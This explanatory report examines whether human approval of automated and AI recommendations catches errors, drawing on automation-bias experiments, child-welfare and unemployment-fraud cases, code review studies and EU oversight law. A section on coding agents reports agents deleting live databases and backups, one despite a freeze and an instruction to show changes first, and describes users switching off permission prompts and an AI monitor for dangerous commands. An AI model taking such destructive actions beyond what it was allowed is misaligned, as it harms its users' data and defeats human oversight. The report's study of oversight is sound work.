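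Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses to the 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid missed | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

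According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student obeyed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter obeyed all six.

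The aid still improved the students' results overall. It led to about 11 more right responses where it was correct and about six more errors where it wasn't. It would have done more harm than good only if each extra error had been nearly twice as harmful as each error it prevented.

The claim about Joan's approval is better tested by comparing the students with the aid acting alone. The aid alone would have handled 88 events correctly, and the students with the aid handled 88.7, so human control made almost no difference to the number of errors. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but responded wrongly to five of the events it had announced correctly.

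The students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was nearly perfect does not explain their obedience. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. It is less clear whether suspicious students did better. A table in the report indicates that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them, but the report's text describes the opposite relationship.

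Pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots later said that the warning alone was not enough to act on.

### Detection rates in medicine and with newer AI tools

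Experience can help reviewers but does not make them reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

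| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category, so they may have stopped somewhat more of the wrong suggestions than the last column shows. Unlike Joan in her first month, they began with ten right suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to relax. An assistant that began badly might have kept them more alert.

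Other medical studies also found that wrong advice harms diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, mentions a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who diagnosed less accurately with wrong AI advice than with no AI. It adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less-experienced doctors but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

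Studies published in 2026 report mixed results for newer tools and give few exact rates. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking the legal requirements of a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant fails to respond. Users caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the paper counts a user as relying too much on a wrong recommendation only where people without the assistant got the answer right. This excludes mistakes people would have made anyway, so more wrong recommendations may have reached the final decisions than the measure indicates.

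People who supervise AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, may find errors harder to spot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking such work. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects.

Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. Their average agreement with its output was 3.85 when it was correct and 2.73 when the researchers had planted an error, so they could often distinguish correct output from errors. Yet they revised their own ratings at similar rates, 17% when the AI was correct and 21% when its output contained a planted error. The 21% does not measure how often experts detected errors, because an expert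 whose own rating was right should not have changed it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection of data, from which a detection rate can be calculated. It reanalyses ten datasets from earlier studies, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. Some participants were medical specialists and others were not experts.

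The AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. In 13 of those, the person's initial answer was right, and people kept it 80% of the time. In the other ten, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement alerted them. Assuming nobody changed their answer in those ten cases, people stopped a little over ten of the 23 errors, a detection rate of about 45%. In another 21 of every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person, but people accepted its answer only 34% of the time, so they rejected about 18% of all its correct recommendations.

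These figures show that a reviewer who sticks to her own opinion can still have a low detection rate. Joan might resist the assistant whenever she disagrees with it and still miss every error they both make.

### Whether the measured rates are good enough

The expected-harm formula used guesses for how often Joan stopped wrong recommendations: 80% of the time in the bad month and 40% once the assistant was accurate. The table uses measured rates instead and keeps the other invented values, which are a loss of 100 for a wrong action, 20 for rejecting a right recommendation and 2 for a review.

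| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right ones rejected | Expected cost, 30% wrong | Expected cost, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the flight aid | 35% | 6% | 22.3 | 3.8 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 28.8 | 6.8 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 20.7 | 6.1 |
| People in the ten datasets | 45% | 18% | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| No reviewer (full automation) | 0% | 0% | 30.0 | 1.0 |
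| Someone who rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 16.0 | 21.8 |

Human approval still limits the damage from a poor assistant, but by much less than in the original calculation, where review cut the expected cost in the bad month by more than two thirds. With the measured rates, review cuts it by between a quarter and a third for most of these groups, and by only 4% for the inexperienced radiologists.

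The measured rates contradict the conclusion that selective review beats total distrust. At every one of them, a company in the bad month would do better if its operators rejected every recommendation, so Joan would do best to approve nothing in the first month. A reviewer who rejects 18% of right recommendations would have to stop about 62% of wrong ones to do as well as one who rejects everything.

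With the accurate assistant, review still costs more than automation. Even if a wrong action cost 1,000, review would cost slightly more (11.1 compared with 10) if reviewers had the rates from the ten datasets.

### Recruiters with a weaker AI

Most of these reviewers had good reason to trust their aid, so the rates could understate how well an operator who has just watched her assistant fail would catch its errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people review a weaker AI more carefully. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults' numeracy, so he knew which decisions were right.

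Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and Dell'Acqua told each of them which accuracy level their AI had. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback on each decision. The estimates below cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

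| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | Not applicable | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score out of 10, including confidence | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, but they did not click on significantly more of the candidate's details.

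The evidence that they also judged more accurately is weaker. They did better than recruiters with the 85% accurate AI on the score that gave credit for justified confidence, but the difference was borderline statistically significant. On the simple count of right and wrong decisions, the gap was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The simple count matters more for an operator who either starts a pump or doesn't.

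The averages also allow a rough estimate of how many errors each group stopped. The better AI was wrong on about 15 of every 100 applications. Recruiters agreed with it on about 74 and were right on about 74, so they must have rejected about eight of its 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of its 85 right ones. By the same calculation, recruiters using the weaker AI rejected about 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of its 75 right ones.

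If so, the detection rate was about 95% with the weaker AI and only about 50% with the better one. In every hundred recommendations, recruiters with the better AI missed about seven wrong ones, compared with one or two for those with the weaker AI. The 95% is suspiciously high. It implies that recruiters agreed with the weaker AI less often than they would have without seeing its recommendations, and small inaccuracies in the averages could change it considerably. But a large difference in detection would fit the extra time that recruiters with the weaker AI spent.

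This fits the earlier expectation that Joan's wariness would help her catch errors in the first month and that she would check less as the assistant improved.

Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time. Dell'Acqua describes recruiters with a good AI as "falling asleep at the wheel", but inattention can't explain this gap, because a recruiter who approved every recommendation without checking it would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters lost far more accuracy by rejecting good recommendations than by accepting bad ones. Even those who knew their AI was almost perfect went against it in about 15% of cases.

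The paper uses a model to explain why doubt might help. In the model, a reviewer always finds the right answer if she checks, but she checks only when the AI's signal leaves her unsure. She is always right with a useless AI, because she checks everything, and with a perfect one, because she doesn't need to check. She makes mistakes with an AI of intermediate quality, which is convincing enough to stop her checking but sometimes wrong. If she underestimates the AI, she checks more and her decisions never get worse. This last result assumes that checking always works, but in the experiment, recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

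Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from more experienced recruiters, which is encouraging for someone who knows her network as well as Joan does. They made the right decision about 3 percentage points more often with the weaker AI than without AI, and about 1 point more often with the better AI. Less experienced recruiters did better with the better AI than with the weaker one, though the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise.

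Even the weaker AI was slightly more accurate than recruiters working alone, so the experiment is weak evidence about an assistant that is worse than its user, as Joan's is in its first month. Recruiters also knew their AI's accuracy from the start, whereas Joan has to learn it from experience.

### When people are better than the AI

Many other experiments have paired people with an AI that was worse than they were. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as Joan does.

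The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in performance measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
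| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows, which split the results by whether people or the AI did better alone, are more useful for Joan's case. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone, so it must have beaten full automation by an even larger margin. Where the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone.

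Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design for both. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When recognising fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

The AI made 27 errors per hundred bird pictures, and at most ten per hundred remained after people made the final decision, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63%. That is higher than the other measured rates, except for the doubtful estimate for the recruiters with the weaker AI. People who are good at a task can apparently also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

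Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Tasks where people outperform an AI may also be tasks where its errors are easy to see. If so, the visibility of the errors would matter more than the person's skill. The results also varied widely between experiments.

The split favours human control in Joan's first month, when she is more accurate than the assistant. From the second month the assistant is more accurate, so her decisions would probably make the results worse than full automation. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests several reasons for such losses, including that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and that they underestimate how good the AI is.

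A company may still have reason to keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy, since the few errors she stops may matter more than the good advice she rejects. The experiments generally measured task performance and did not weigh errors by the harm they would do on a water network.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an exception to this pattern. People without the assistant did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement, but people who used it did better than the assistant alone on most of them. Breaking the decision into separate requirements may have made each recommendation easier to check, but the results don't establish that this was the reason.

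### Remedies and their costs

Skitka's report also describes an attempt to reduce automation bias. The 144 students in this experiment each received one of three kinds of training and did a shorter version of the flight task.

| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed, of six | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check them | 3.31 | 45% |
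| They must check them, with an explanation of the errors that people make with such aids | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It takes little effort to provide and had a fairly large effect, but the students did the task straight after the training, so the benefit might not last through months of night shifts. The explanation also didn't reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

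Students did not obey significantly fewer wrong instructions when the word "Verify" was added to each instruction, or when a second crew member shared responsibility for watching the display while also doing arithmetic problems. A company that asks a colleague to check Joan's work may therefore gain little for the extra salary.

A second person may be more useful if both people reach their answers independently. Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person decides without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

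This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. On Joan's network, that would mean having another qualified operator available all night and waiting for a second opinion on up to half of the recommendations.

The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate, but when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI and rejected its wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, whereas people who received advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The procedure is better at stopping people from ignoring good advice than from approving bad advice, so it would help Joan more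 in her second month than in her first.

Joan could do the first half of this by herself, by choosing an action from the sensor readings before she opens the recommendation. She would then notice any disagreement, and people in the ten datasets usually resisted wrong advice when it conflicted with their own first choice. But she would have to analyse every case in full, which would take up most of the time the assistant was meant to save, and she would still miss the errors that she and the assistant both made.

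*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In 20 of them, the procedure had more than one step, and people typically answered, saw the advice and answered again. These studies may overstate how often an operator would catch a wrong recommendation if she saw it before forming her own view.

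Explanations and better displays have been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the dataset with expert dermatologists that Berger and colleagues analysed, explanations brought no improvement over plain advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is a benefit if the company makes sure operators don't mistake greater confidence for greater accuracy.

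Attempts to improve how people use advice helped in seven of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so a water company would need to test any of these remedies on its own operators before paying for it. It could, for example, plant wrong recommendations in a training simulator and count how many the operators approve.

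## Deployed systems with and without a human decision

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong scores in real child-protection cases. A public agency could hardly introduce such errors deliberately to see whether its staff would stop them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined how staff treated the wrong scores.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

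Call workers at the county's hotline hear allegations of abuse or neglect and decide which families a social worker should investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records. The score reflected how likely it was that someone would report the family again or that a child would end up living away from home. If the score for living away from home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

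Because of the fault, the database sometimes returned zeros for families that did have records, and the model calculated their scores from those zeros. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. For calls up to December 2017, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the displayed one.

| What the screen showed | Share of cases workers sent for investigation |
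|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers stopped 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, close to the 45% detection rate in the ten laboratory datasets. They also declined some correctly labeled cases, though fewer than 34%.

Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points below the correct one, they referred families for investigation about as often when the mandatory label was wrongly missing as when it was shown. The investigations suggest that workers were right to refer these families. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

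Call workers had information that the fault didn't affect. They heard the allegation and could open the family's records, which they had learned to judge cases from before the tool existed. The fault made some families with long histories look as if they had none, a mistake that anyone who opened the file could easily spot.

Workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Someone who decides mainly from the call and gives the score only a little weight will get many of these cases right without detecting an error. But workers did use the tool. Among families whose recalculated score would have qualified them for the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share of all cases they investigated was about 45% in both periods.

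De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the results highlight the risks of full automation. This seems right for scores that were too low, because a system that acted on the displayed score would have left many of those families without a visit. The evidence on mandatory labels is less clear. No social worker visited the families that call workers declined, so nobody knows how many of the correct labels the call workers should have followed. Many of the mistaken labels were also only slightly wrong. A family that should have scored 17 may well need a visit, so sending one is hardly a failure. The county also never ran the hotline without call workers, so the comparison with automation is calculated rather than observed.

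### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, that identified claimants suspected of fraud and often completed the case without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the system flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, reached a finding by following fixed logic trees, sent out the notice and started to collect the money. Staff could carry out any stage except producing the questionnaire, but the system could also complete every stage by itself.

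Claimants had some chance to stop a wrong finding by answering the questionnaire, which worked like a veto. However, according to the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants received a fraud finding if they didn't return it or if they picked certain multiple-choice answers. A claimant who had moved house or stopped checking her messages could miss her chance to answer.

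A common error arose because employers reported wages by quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gave her $500 in every week, so she appeared to be working while claiming benefits.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every case in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant hadn't appealed. It published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

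| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Many accounts, including an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

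Findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often as the computer's own, but they were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the findings with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to an interim count in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on averaged wages, which helps explain the high error rate. Spreading wages evenly was the agency's own practice, so an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the computer's mistake. Lehner and colleagues' model had predicted that a reviewer is less useful when she and the aid make the same errors, and this shared rule guaranteed that they would. The agency stopped averaging wages because the US Department of Labor disallowed it.

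The comparison between 85% and 44% is not a fair test of human review. The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases they handled may have had stronger or weaker evidence of fraud than the rest. Staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the improvement may have come from asking the claimant what happened, which a computer could have done better than MiDAS did.

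The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty. It left out wrong flags that investigators dismissed, so its figures don't give a detection rate, the share of wrong flags that investigators caught. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags sent to investigators were wrong, as with the computer's own findings, and investigators confirmed all 15 correct ones. For 44% of the confirmed findings to be wrong, they would have had to confirm about 12 wrong flags and dismiss the other 73, a detection rate of 86%. If only 44 of every 100 flags were wrong, they could have produced the same result by confirming every flag.

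In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had received benefits she wasn't due but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered to claimants because a fraud finding brought penalties and the state could take the money from their wages. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and the Ford School describes a later $20 million settlement that claimants waited nearly nine years for.

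The agency stopped automatic findings in August 2015 and left the decision to trained staff. It has not published a comparable error rate for the staff's fraud findings. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure covers all kinds of decisions, and people are more likely to appeal when they think the agency is wrong. It still suggests that restoring the human decision didn't make the agency's decisions reliable.

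### Coding agents that deleted live data

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on its user's systems, so a mistake can take effect within seconds. Three destructive actions by these agents in 2025 and 2026 each lacked a human decision in a different way.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The approval requirement existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent had access to delete the database, and nothing in the software made it wait for approval.

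Lemkin could limit the damage only afterwards. The agent's output stated that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and build a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separate databases and the planning mode limit what an agent can do, so they don't depend on it following instructions.

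In the best-documented case of 2026, the user, Alexey Grigorev, himself gave up the chance to check changes before they were made. Grigorev runs the course platform DataTalks.Club and describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service with Terraform, a program that sets up or removes cloud infrastructure in two steps. It first lists the planned changes and then carries them out, so a person can read the list in between.

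Grigorev admitted that he let the agent, Claude Code, run both steps without reviewing the plan. A reader quoted this admission in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), an online discussion started by the user dsr12, and objected that confirming the plan is the whole purpose of having two steps. The agent eventually ran a command that deleted the course platform's live infrastructure, including its database, which Grigorev later restored.

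Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and describes a chain of small decisions that each seemed reasonable. One was to let the two websites share the same infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against this, but Grigorev didn't think a separate setup was worth the trouble or the cost. As the person in charge, he rejected a good recommendation and then failed to check a harmful action.

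In April 2026 an AI agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. According to TechSpot's summary of his account, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's system did not ask anyone to confirm it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own output, and adds that the company eventually got its data back.

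These cases do not show how often agents cause such damage or how often approval prevents it. They became news because nobody stopped the agent, and a user who rejects a dangerous command has little reason to write about it. They do show that an approval step protects a system only if the agent cannot act without it. If Joan's assistant has a live connection to the pumps and only a written instruction to wait for her, it could operate them without her approval, even though she has an approval button.

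### How often people approve

Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or take another action, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem approval fatigue.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove this, for the same reason that a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are stubborn. If 99% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users' 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more telling. Some rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, but they show that the same users don't approve everything. Plans come less often than permission requests and give the user something to judge. Joan might likewise give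 more thought to one plan for the night's pumping than to each of 30 separate pump starts.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests turned off. An organisation may therefore require human approval while its users let the program act without it.

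Anthropic replaces most manual approvals with a second AI system that blocks dangerous actions. In the company's own trial, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while this system blocked 89%. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the second AI system.

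This is one of the few direct comparisons between a human decision and an automated one in everyday use, but it has weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, not all sessions, and an AI model judged how serious the harm was. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Running a water network is more like that kind of work than like routine programming.

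### When output doubles and reviewers don't

A reviewer can be willing to check but lack the time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reads before it goes into the product.

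The company reached the target after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the workforce had also grown, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
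| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. Reviewers could apparently do only a fixed amount of careful reading, and the extra work got either a quick approval or no human review.

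The shortage of attention affected all the code, though, and reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance.

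The obvious signs of quality didn't get worse. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the lost human reviews may have been stopping few errors, or the automated reviews may have caught what people used to catch. The harm may also not have shown up yet, because these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out some harm. They also describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools.

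Public software projects show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or use it heavily. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI were reviewed by someone other than the author, and this share held steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was therefore already low before agents were in use.

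*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that most pull requests produced by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone. This is the most worrying of the findings on review, because an outsider with an AI tool would seem to need more checking than a core developer.

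The claim about Joan's approval depends on the number of recommendations as well as their accuracy. If the company doubled the number of pumps the assistant controls and kept one operator on the night shift, Joan would have half as long for each decision. The approval rule would be the same, and her name would still appear beside every action in the log.

### The legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of many such systems. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, override or disregard the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

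The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply, so Joan's assistant could fall under Article 14. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. MiDAS did this kind of work, but it ran on fixed logic trees, so it might not count as AI under the Act. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

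Other governments have made similar rules, two of which are mentioned in a paper carried by the European Corporate Governance Institute. A Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses automation for high-impact decisions, and a Washington State law requires that a person reviewing facial recognition have the authority to change the outcome. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, and questions the assumption that it keeps anyone accountable.

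Ben Green made the best-known objection to such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence is against this, and that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and when that person fails, the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility.

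Green would have an agency first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only if its case was approved. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

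The Allegheny study appeared two years before Green's article, but it provides the most direct counterevidence from a real agency. It shows that trained staff with their own sources of information can make up for some of an algorithm's errors, so the claim that people can't is too general. But the call workers had advantages that a policy can't create simply by requiring a human decision, and even they followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels.

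Article 14 also requires more than a person's signature. It puts duties on the designer, and together with Article 26 it covers several of the conditions that helped in Allegheny County, such as training and the authority to disagree. The law therefore takes some account of reviewers' limits, but it is less clear that reviewers can overcome them. In Skitka's experiment, students who had learned about the errors people make with such aids still followed more than two fifths of the wrong instructions. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must stop.

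The paper that ECGI carries makes a different criticism, which partly supports human oversight. It argues that most rules judge the algorithm's predictions as if the algorithm decided alone, even when those rules require a person to decide. A regulator who accepted this criticism would test the person and the system together. An assistant with 90% accuracy might pass a test by itself and still lead to poor decisions if operators reject its good recommendations, while a less accurate one might be safe if staff catch its mistakes. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works would call for much the same test.

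MiDAS also supports Green because investigators who reviewed cases one at a time kept averaging wages, even though this was wrong in thousands of cases. The practice ended only when another institution with the power to change the rule stopped it. Joan could be in a similar position if her company's manual contained the mistake that the assistant had learned. She might approve every recommendation carefully and in line with her training, and the error would continue until someone outside the control room examined the manual.
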